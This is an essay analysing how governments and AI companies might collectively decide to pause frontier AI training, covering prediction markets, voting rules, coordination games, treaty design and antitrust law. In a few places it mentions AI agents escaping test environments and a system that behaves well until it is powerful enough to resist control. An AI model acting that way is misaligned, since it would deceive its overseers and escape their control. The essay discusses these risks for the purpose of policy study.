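To decide on a pause, a legislature might define an index from 0 to 100 and order statisticians to calculate it in ten years. Traders could then buy and sell two contracts, each of which pays one dollar per point of the index. The first counts only if the government pauses training, and the second only if it continues. If the pause contract trades at $64 and the other at $60, the government pauses, and the exchange cancels all trades in the second contract and refunds the money. A trader who paid $64 for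 a pause contract gains $6 if the index turns out to be 70, and loses $6 if it is 58.

Hanson mainly argues that betting rewards people for knowing things. A trader who thinks a price is too low can profit by buying, and her purchase moves the price towards the truth. People who know little tend to stay out or lose their money. Hanson would not simply put today's experts in charge, because they might serve their own interests and would soon stop being the people who knew most. He points out that betting markets beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales.

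Futarchy could also bring out evidence that AI companies would rather hide. An engineer who had seen a model fail a safety test could profit by betting on a pause, and everyone else could take the change in price as a warning. However, her employer might forbid her to trade.

### Bets that nobody can collect

A bet on human extinction can never pay out, because nobody would be left to collect, whereas prediction markets on printer sales pay out within months. Suppose the index would be zero if everyone died, and traders agree on these invented figures.

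| Policy | Chance of extinction | Index if people survive | True expected index | Likely market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10% | 70 | 63 | $70 |
| Pause | 2% | 66 | 64.7 | $66 |

Pausing is better once the risk of extinction is included. But traders care only about cases where they can collect, so they would pay up to $70 for the continue contract and $66 for the pause contract. The government would therefore continue training, even though every trader knew that pausing was better.

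Hanson suggested in 2008 that people could trade tickets to a refuge, and that the tickets' price would rise if traders feared a catastrophe. This might work for a pandemic or a nuclear war that some people could survive underground, but it is much less promising for AI that could find the refuge.

A legislature could instead let people bet on warning signs, such as how often AI agents break out of test environments in the next two years, and traders could collect on those bets. But a low count would be falsely reassuring if a system behaved well only until it was powerful enough to resist control. Officials would also have to decide how many escapes justified a pause.

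### Does the price show what a pause would do?

Even when bets can pay out, a market on what happens if the government pauses may not show what the pause itself would cause. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control.

| Policy | Index if AI is easy to control | Index if AI is hard to control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 80 | 30 | 55 |
| Pause | 70 | 50 | 60 |

On average, a pause raises the index by five points. Suppose traders expect ministers to see secret test results and to pause only if AI is hard to control. The pause contract is then worth $50, because it applies only if AI is hard to control, and the continue contract is worth $80. Anyone who read the gap between these prices as the effect of a pause would conclude that a pause lowers the index by 30 points.

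Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, made this objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), though others had raised it since at least 2015. The objection is that correlation is not causation. Hanson accepts the basic point. In *Decision Selection Bias* he gives the example of a company whose board may dismiss its chief executive. The markets estimate the share price conditional on each decision, which can differ from the price that each decision would cause.

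Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025) that the problem is limited and fixable. The distortion arises when decision-makers act on information that traders lacked when they set the price. If insiders could trade until the last moment, and the government then followed the price automatically, ministers would have no private information left to act on.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the flaw remains even without the outside events in earlier critics' examples. Even when the market makes the decision, a bet on a pause counts only if the pause wins, which might happen because other traders have learned that the economy is strong enough to afford one. A careful trader will therefore pay for the good economic news as well as for the effect of the pause, and the price will mix the two.

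Hanson notes that random decisions would solve this more reliably, and has suggested randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market would otherwise approve. A lottery draw can't depend on secret tests or economic news, so bets that count only after a random rejection give a fair estimate of what would happen without the policy. To get an equally good estimate of what would happen with it, the government would sometimes have to adopt a policy at random too. Randomizing is reasonable for small, repeated decisions. But if the market had judged that pausing AI training was safer, it would be hard to justify to the public that training will continue because of a one-in-twenty draw.

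*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how the dispute moved in 2025 to Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, and where users set up markets to test the question. An artificial market can show whether traders confuse correlation with causation, but it can't show how large the error would be in a decision about AI. A cryptocurrency project called MetaDAO has used conditional markets with real money to govern itself. It can judge a decision by the price of its own token, which traders see at once, whereas a government would wait years for its welfare index.

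### Who defines welfare, and who moves the price?

Futarchy leaves values to elected representatives, which gives whoever writes the welfare index a great deal of power. Suppose the index combines income and safety. Continuing training would score 80 for income and 40 for safety, while a pause would score 60 and 70. If *w* is the weight on income, continuing wins when

80*w* + 40(1 − *w*) > 60*w* + 70(1 − *w*), or *w* > 0.6.

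A legislature that sets the weight at 0.65 will get continued training, and one that sets it at 0.55 will get a pause, even if traders' predictions are perfect. Hanson would start with something like gross domestic product and let representatives add health, inequality, leisure and the environment. He considers the system neutral between ideologies because voters can choose any goals they like. But legislators who already know how each goal affects AI policy could pick the index that produces the policy they want.

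A later legislature could also change a long-lived index before the bets pay out, so traders would be betting partly on future politics. Hanson (2013) works through thirty-three design issues in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, so he doesn't claim that the basic idea is ready to use.

A rich trader might also try to move the price. An AI company that stands to lose billions from a pause could sell pause contracts until their price fell from $64 to $58, below the $60 price of contracts for continuing. Hanson replies that other traders could then profit by buying at $58. He has some support from a laboratory experiment he published with Ryan Oprea and David Porter in 2006, in which participants with a reason to distort prices failed to make them less accurate.

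The reply is weaker for conditional contracts. If the company succeeds, training continues, the exchange cancels every bet conditional on a pause, and the company gets its money back. It loses money only if other traders push the price back up and the pause goes ahead. Those traders earn nothing unless that happens. Basing the decision on the average price over several weeks would make manipulation harder, because the company would have to hold the price down for longer while its opponents looked for funds.

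### A voting rule for each stage of AI development

In their 2026 proposal for collective control of AI, Bachmann and colleagues match rules to the decisions at each stage of development instead of looking for one best rule. The rules come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions.

| Stage | What people would decide | Suggested rules |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising a use | Which tests a system must pass, and how strictly | Voting for several winners; medians for the thresholds |
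| Collecting data | The mix of data, and what to exclude | "Portioning", which combines people's preferred mixes into one |
| Labelling data | The right label when annotators disagree | Majority or weighted votes, or keeping a spread of labels |
| Choosing the model's internal design | Trade-offs such as accuracy against energy use | A vote among workable designs, or vetoes for minorities |
| Fine-tuning | Which values the model should follow | Voting for several winners |
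| Running the finished system | Its information sources and principles | Portioning and other votes held in advance |

Voting rules that pick several winners can protect minorities. Suppose 60% of voters support one list of ten principles for an AI model, 40% support another, and the model's constitution has room for ten. If the most popular principles win, the majority gets all ten. A proportional rule gives the majority six and the minority four.

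The median is useful for thresholds because it gives people little reason to exaggerate. Suppose five people want to set the compute limit for a pause at 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. The median is 10²⁵. If the person who wants 10²⁴ claims to want 10²⁰, the median is still 10²⁵. If the exponents were averaged instead, her claim would lower the limit from 10²⁵ to about 10²⁴·². The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply here because the median relies on Black's condition, which rules out some rankings.

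Minority vetoes could also help with the choice between continuing, pausing and banning. Under one such rule, the proportional veto core, any group of more than a third of the voters can rule out one of three options. Among the 100 legislators described earlier, the 40 who rank a ban last could rule it out, and the 60 who rank continuing last could rule that out. That would leave the pause, although only 35 legislators rank it first. Bachmann and colleagues suggest this rule for technical designs but don't apply it to a pause.

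They also want to test whether a finished system responds to the people it affects. One test checks whether a group ever gets a worse answer because it stated its preferences. Another counts how often everyone prefers the answer the system would have given if it had ignored them all to its actual answer. Auditors could run these tests on thousands of questions and publish the failure rates. Equal treatment is not enough to pass, because a system that ignored everyone would also treat them equally.

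The proposal works less well for deciding whether to halt frontier training. Bachmann and colleagues assume that each use of a general-purpose system needs its own authorisation, but a model could escape during training, before anyone had proposed a use for it. Their thresholds would have to apply to training runs too. They also leave the design of institutions to others and do not test the proposal. They suggest that a deliberative council, advised by experts, might decide how much weight each affected group should have, but that would bring back the problems of choosing and informing its members.

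### The five powers and the designer

| Power | Colorado's polls | Taiwan's hackathon | Futarchy | Collective control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Party leaders and the bills' sponsors | The government and competing teams | Legislators who define welfare, and whoever may propose policies | Whoever lists the options at each stage |
| Supplying the evidence | Legislators, lobbyists and officials | Competing teams | Traders, including insiders | Developers and expert advisers |
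| Choosing | Party leaders, after seeing the poll | Voters and a panel | Traders, according to the money they risk | Affected groups |
| Blocking | Party leaders | The government, by not adopting a project | The legislature, if it can repeal the result | Minorities, where the rule gives them a veto |
| Carrying out | State agencies | Ministries and winning teams | Government, and statisticians who settle the bets | Developers |
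| Designing the rule | Hansen and RadicalxChange | The government | Economists and legislators | Open; it could itself go to a vote |

Futarchy would probably shift the most power, because it would move decisions from officials to people with money to bet, many of whom could live abroad. Quadratic voting with equal credits spreads power more evenly, but it leaves a lot of influence with whoever designs the ballot.

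Suppose 60 people want a pause and 40 want to continue, and each has 100 credits. If the pause is the only question, everyone casts 10 votes and the pause wins by 600 to 400. The designer then adds three questions on housing, which matter as much as AI to the 60 and not at all to the 40. Pause supporters now spend 25 credits on each question, which gives them 5 votes on each. The pause loses by 400 to 300, although nobody has changed their mind and everyone still has the same number of credits. A designer could do this by accident, and an outsider who saw only the totals could not tell that the extra questions had changed the result.

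## What if one company or country goes ahead alone?

Some members of a group may ignore the result of a vote, however the votes are counted. If five companies can train a dangerous AI system and four vote to stop, the fifth can still train it. A pause therefore works only if every capable developer stops.

### The unilateralist's curse

One developer going ahead alone would be a problem even if every developer cared only about the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that when several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgment, the most optimistic of them decides for all. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner who expected "little harm", imported a dozen or two, and their descendants became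 one of the country's most hated pests.

Suppose a step is harmful, and each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If five actors each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty actors, it is 88%. If three of the five had to agree before anyone could go ahead, the chance of wrongly going ahead would be less than 1%.

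Vetoes create the opposite problem, because one actor's mistake can block a beneficial step. If each of the five actors has a 10% chance of wrongly judging such a step harmful, and any of them can veto it, at least one will block it 41% of the time.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Harmful step goes ahead | Beneficial step is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
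| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A government that fears a disaster much more than a delay might reasonably ask for four approvals. But without an enforceable rule, the top row describes frontier developers' situation, where one approval is enough.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who want the common good and could take or block a step alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting alone. The simplest way is to share evidence and reasoning until everyone agrees. This can fail if people still disagree after hearing the same facts, or if the facts are dangerous to share.

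Each actor can also allow for the possibility that it is the outlier. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and five companies each run a separate test that is right 90% of the time. A company whose test indicates the system is safe can be 90% confident that it is. But its decision matters only if the other four hold back. If they hold back because their tests indicated danger, the chance that the system is safe is 1 in 730. Careful bidders at auctions reason similarly, because the winner is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

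*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse is not a flaw in collective action as such, since people who take account of their own fallibility can largely avoid it. That is right, but a company also needs to know why its rivals have held back. If they simply lack the chips, it can infer nothing from their inaction about whether going ahead is wise.

Actors can also keep their own opinions but defer to the group when they act. They might obey an existing law, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else. A vote is better because it also reduces the effect of one person's mistakes.

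It is less clear who should vote. A company that thought frontier AI too dangerous may never have built the ability to train it, so limiting the vote to companies with that ability would leave out some of the most cautious. Bostrom and his co-authors also consider excluding anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result, since that voter, unlike the others, would give up no freedom.

### When conformity goes wrong

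As with Condorcet's jury theorem, a vote helps much less when voters make the same errors. If all five companies rely on one safety test, the unilateralist's curse is weaker, but a vote adds no protection. If that test passes a dangerous system 10% of the time, the system goes ahead 10% of the time whether one company can decide or three must agree.

Companies may also share a bias. If commercial pressure makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right, a majority is even more likely to be wrong. If racing is the industry norm, conforming could mean racing. Bostrom and his co-authors accept that existing institutions can be biased, and that obeying national laws may only move the curse to the level of countries, where the most permissive one decides.

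Sometimes the dissenter is right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that it is "not at all clear" that conformity would have improved history overall, but they reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession to argue for the opposite conclusion.

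In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and so helped to start Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. A government that speeds up its AI research because it expects a rival to do so could make the same mistake.

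The principle seems more persuasive for training a dangerous system than for reporting one. If an employee wrongly claims that a model failed a safety test, others can check the claim and the company loses some time, but there may be no way to correct the error if a company wrongly trains the model.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Real companies and governments also want to win. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In their September essay on pacing AI, Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt.

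Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to pause or race. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first, and the numbers are invented.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

| Stag hunt | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both paused. In the stag hunt, A wants to race only if B does. The name comes from Rousseau's parable in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare.

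A stag hunt can still end badly. If A thinks B will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 4*q* to A and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so A should pause only if *q* is more than two thirds. Suppose A has four rivals, any one of which can ruin the pause. If each is 90% likely to keep its word, all four will do so only 66% of the time, which is just under two thirds, so A races.

The two tables differ only in what a company gets by racing while its rival pauses. Landemore and Tang think it gets less than it would from a shared slowdown, because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Whether they are right depends on how likely that is and how valuable the lead would be. Let *W* be the value of winning safely, *D* the harm of a catastrophe and *c* its probability if one side races alone. Racing alone is worth (1 − *c*)*W* − *cD*, which is less than the 4 from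 a shared pause if

*c* > (*W* − 4)/(*W* + *D*).

If winning is worth 10 and a catastrophe is a loss of 50, the race is a stag hunt for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 10%. If winning is worth 30, that threshold rises to about 33%. President Trump's insistence on winning the race implies a very large *W*. Altman told the UN Security Council that even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe was not "remotely acceptable", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). His statement implies a very large *D*, so the two men could be playing different games.

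The leader and the laggard may also see different payoffs. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter. In one of its four outcomes, called Trust, both sides would rather pause but each fears that the other will race, as in a stag hunt. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, Subversion ends if the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but having fewer chips doesn't end it. If the model is right, showing a rival evidence of danger could do more to bring about a pause than restricting its chip supply.

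Distrust of the other side's motives can also prevent a pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before it called for the option of a pause. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* calling Amodei's September proposal an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". A Chinese official who thinks the offer is a trick will put *q* low and race, even if he would much prefer a joint pause.

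Landemore and Tang's account fits what the heads of the AI companies say about the danger, but those statements are weak evidence. In both tables A gains if B pauses, so A has a reason to promise restraint even if it intends to race. No company stopped in response to the 2023 letter, as one would expect in either game. Their account also has to be true of every capable developer. If four companies are in a stag hunt and a fifth is in a prisoner's dilemma, the fifth will race, and the others will too if they expect that. The stag hunt is a plausible description of the companies, but nobody has yet shown that it applies to the US and Chinese governments.

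### Pledges that bind only if others join

An assurance mechanism lets each party hold back because it can trust or verify that the others do too. One kind is an assurance contract, which binds nobody until enough parties have signed. For example, several American states have agreed to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with a majority of the electors have joined.

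Suppose A and B can sign a contract to pause that takes effect only if both sign. In both games, A loses nothing by signing if B refuses, and gets 4 instead of 2 if B signs. The games differ once the contract is in force. In a stag hunt, A has no reason to cheat as long as it can see B complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, cheating raises A's payoff from 4 to 5, so the contract needs penalties. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty must exceed 2 to deter it.

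Choosing how many parties must sign before a pause takes effect is difficult. If every capable party must sign, any one of them can block the agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 must be ratified by 44 named countries, and it has never entered into force. If fewer signatures are required, a pause could begin while a party that hasn't signed keeps training.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a conditional pause for AI companies. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons. If a model has such a capability, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers are told so they can stop work on similar models. The companies then study the danger and resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

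This scheme has the same weakness as a veto because one failure stops everyone. If five developers of safe models run independent tests that each give a false alarm 10% of the time, at least one test will raise an alarm 41% of the time. A prompt second test by someone else would shorten these pauses. *Response to Coordinated pausing* points out that developers may also worry about falling behind. That worry might lead them to avoid looking hard for dangers that would oblige them to stop.

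### The offers of 2026

Anthropic made the clearest offer on 4 June. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the company said it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and said the terms of a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who judges.

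OpenAI took a different position in a report published the day before, arguing that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. In late July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked for the means to slow down later and did not promise to stop.

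The promises at the Security Council in September were less conditional. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again, and Amodei said that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make its releases safe. But neither named a condition for slowing down that an outsider could check. Yoshua Bengio told the same meeting that the race "is not a law of nature" but a product of choices, and that companies' claims to be trapped in it should not be accepted.

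On 30 November both companies published new proposals. OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of having to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI did not specify in its plan where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

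Amodei asked for a law instead. Under his plan, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, and public agencies or licensed testers could block training or release. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Because Anthropic gave up training time, the delay is better evidence than a speech that it is willing to slow down, though six weeks is short.

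It is unclear whether Anthropic's June offer still stands. Amodei's new essay calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might overtake the democracies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes him to mean a pause without China, and asks whether he would support one that included everyone relevant. The answer matters because a conditional promise is useful to rivals only if they know the condition.

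### What inspectors would need to see

The test-ban treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. The New Indian Express cites this to argue that verification limits what a treaty can ban. Satellites could count missile launchers for later arms agreements, but they cannot measure how fast an AI system is improving itself. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering users' questions.

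A cap on computing power is easier to check than a cap on progress because inspectors can find large clusters of chips. But they would still need access to the machines or their records to tell training from ordinary use, and they would have to detect cheating before a training run finished. They would have to do this in every country with a capable laboratory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's conditions as an extremely complex form of arms control.

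The outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could do some of this work. Mowshowitz reports that they have not received the full access employees have, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. A rival has even more reason than an evaluator to want those secrets, so an inspectorate would have to confirm that a company had stopped without revealing how it trains its models.

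OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, Diario TI reports. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its systems more capable. OpenAI also calculates its figures on internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

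### Is a joint pause legal?

Companies that trust one another could still break American antitrust law by agreeing to pause AI development. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the reason, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause could be one of these, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

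Felstead finds that the risk depends on which version of coordinated pausing the companies choose.

| Version | Why a company stops | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | It decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | It has a contract with an auditor who tests every company's models | Intermediate, because one company's failure still stops the others |
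| Formal agreement | It has promised its competitors | High, because a court may see a plain limit on output |
| Law | A statute requires it | Largely removed |

The commitments, notices and penalties that would make a pause credible are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement. Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because its worst risks fall on people who are not party to any sale, but bad engineering also endangers such people, for example when a bridge collapses.

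No court has ruled on an AI pause, and a company's lawyers may not want theirs to be the first case. A company that lost could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that an existing law protecting joint research would protect companies only partly. The firm thinks companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable, but that would not assure any of them that the others had slowed down.

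In his September essay, Amodei therefore suggested government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse", and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect established companies from newcomers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, makes a similar charge against Amodei's proposed law, because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones. The conflict of interest these critics identify is real, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented. A pause would also benefit the leader more than a company frozen in fifth place, which therefore has more reason to refuse or cheat.

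A waiver would let willing companies cooperate, but it would not restrain an unwilling one. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei wrote in November, as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Eleven weeks after his first essay, there was still no such law. An American law would also not bind a laboratory in China. Congress could make the law a conditional pledge that takes effect only when China adopts a similar limit and inspectors can confirm it, but American training would continue until then.

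## Whose votes count when the effects cross borders?

An American law to halt frontier AI training could affect people in every country, but only Americans elect the Congress that would pass it. A wider vote might seem fairer, but somebody would first have to decide who could take part. Another vote can't settle that, because it would need its own list of voters. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

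The choice of who votes can reverse the result. Suppose 55% of Americans want AI training to continue and 60% of everyone else wants a pause. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so training continues if only they vote, but a pause wins with about 59% if everyone votes.

### Affected, or subject to the law?

Most countries use territory or nationality to decide who may vote. The philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), regards these as rough substitutes for what matters, whose interests a decision affects. But who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who votes. A Kenyan farmer may hardly notice if Congress pauses AI training, but she may suffer as much as any American if Congress lets it continue and a system escapes human control. Goodin avoids this circularity by giving a vote to everyone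 whom any possible decision might affect. He accepts that this could give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything.

Being affected by a decision does not always give someone a right to vote on it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer matters greatly to all of them, but none has a right to vote on it. Similarly, a foreign investor who would lose money from an American pause has a weak claim to vote on it. The farmer's claim is stronger because her life could be at stake.

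A rival principle gives a say only to those who must obey a law. Robert Dahl defended a version of it in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). The principle would support giving a vote to an Indian engineer who lives in California, and perhaps some say to a foreign company that rents American chips, but it would give the Kenyan farmer no say. Because no law would bind her, she would also have no say if Congress did nothing, even though that might be more dangerous for her. The principle suits ordinary regulation, but it works poorly when a country exposes outsiders to a risk without requiring anything of them.

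The two principles lead to more similar conclusions when countries enforce a pause abroad. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, members could sabotage or bomb data centres in countries that never joined. People in those countries would have to obey a rule backed by force, so they would be entitled to a say even under the narrower principle.

### People who do not exist yet

If AI permanently disempowers humanity, many of the people who lose most will be born after the mistake is made. About 130 million babies are born each year, and at that rate, births over little more than 60 years would equal the number of people now alive. If each future person had a vote, whoever voted on their behalf could outvote everyone now alive. Goodin's circle is also harder to avoid in this case, because the decision may determine whether future people exist.

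Some countries have appointed an official to speak for future generations. From 2001, Israel had a commissioner who could demand time to assess a bill, but parliament did not replace him when his term ended in 2006. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, who can make recommendations to public bodies but can't overrule them. An official like this could make a government explain how a decision on AI would affect people a century from now. The official would find it harder to decide whether to support a pause in AI development, because a pause might save future people from extinction or leave them poorer, and they can't correct a representative who guesses wrong. Giving the official a right to be heard, or to delay a decision briefly, therefore seems easier to justify than giving the official a block of votes.

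### Does AI need democratic control at all?

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raises five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues, among other things, that supporters have given too little reason for it, that it takes a lot of resources, and that it is the wrong response to injustice. He would rather make the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions more democratic. That is a sensible reply to anyone who wants a public consultation on every chatbot, but it doesn't help the Kenyan farmer, because a more democratic American agency would still answer only to Americans.

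*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) addresses the related question of whether the people affected or experts in ethics should choose an AI system's values. Reasonable people disagree about what is right, and even about whether there is a right answer, so nobody can defend a set of values by proving it correct. Public approval might provide a different kind of justification.

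One argument for requiring public approval of an AI system's values is that whoever sets them might otherwise coerce its users. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this is always true. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat, its owner can use another assistant or go to the shop. The owner is coerced only if there is no reasonable alternative, so preventing monopolies might protect users without a vote. Experts could also allow for moral disagreement by giving each moral theory a weight and choosing the option that does best overall. And any democratic procedure assumes values, such as equal votes, that some people may reasonably reject. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts alone or the public alone may not be enough, and they favour combining the two in at least some cases.

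Their point about alternatives is much weaker when the decision is whether to halt training. A developer can't choose a different law without leaving the country, and nobody can move away from a system that threatens everyone. So outsiders have a stronger case for a say in this decision than in how a chatbot should behave.

### How states decide together

In practice governments would cast the votes, and four rules are common.

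| Rule | Example | What it takes to decide | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | UN General Assembly | A majority of states voting, or two thirds on important questions | Small states |
| Weighted votes | International Monetary Fund | 85% of the votes on the biggest questions | Rich states, above all the United States |
| Consensus | Conference on Disarmament | No member objects | Any state that prefers the default |
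| Great-power veto | UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes, and no veto | The five permanent members |

With one vote each, the 97 smallest of the UN's 193 members could form a majority while representing less than 5% of the world's people. Weighting votes by population would correct this, but China and India would then have about 35% of the votes. At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend mainly on a country's economic weight. The United States has about 16.5%, which is enough to block any decision that needs 85% of the votes.

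Consensus can let one country stop everyone else, even though it looks like the gentlest of these rules. Since 2009 Pakistan has prevented the Conference on Disarmament from negotiating a ban on making the material for nuclear bombs. Under the same rule, a government that wanted AI training to continue could block negotiations to halt it.

None of these rules counts the views of people who disagree with their own government. A country's leader casts its whole vote, whether that leader is a dictator or a president elected by 51% of voters.

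### A council of two

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, combine consensus with a great-power veto. Any country could join their treaty, but its Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China, and could act only if all its members agreed. Each member could also veto decisions by the technical body that runs the treaty from day to day. Other countries could attend a conference every three years and recommend amendments, but the council could ignore their recommendations. An amendment would take effect for every country in the treaty once the council's members agreed.

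In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the compute limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Even if researchers found a way to build a dangerous system with less compute, either government could restore the old limit by withholding its consent.

The council's members could also protect themselves. Inspecting a suspicious site at short notice would require the council's consensus, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one in Texas, while Kenya would have no such protection. The draft partly compensates for this by letting both powers gather their own intelligence, and by letting any member act alone against a dangerous project, with military force as a last resort. The council would review such attacks afterwards, but if the consensus rule applies to those reviews, the United States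 could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. It would have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence. A small country could hardly keep an AI industry if it left on these terms, but it is less clear who would make the United States or China comply with them.

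### An American majority

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the research organisation Forethought, proposes that governments jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of halting its development. AGI here means AI that does essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Forethought labels the note as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

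The project would divide ownership as follows, with votes in proportion.

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and Germany | 15% |
| Countries that follow the project's rules | 10% |
| Other countries and companies that buy shares | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. For major decisions, such as which values to give the AI and when to deploy it, the proposal's main text requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes.

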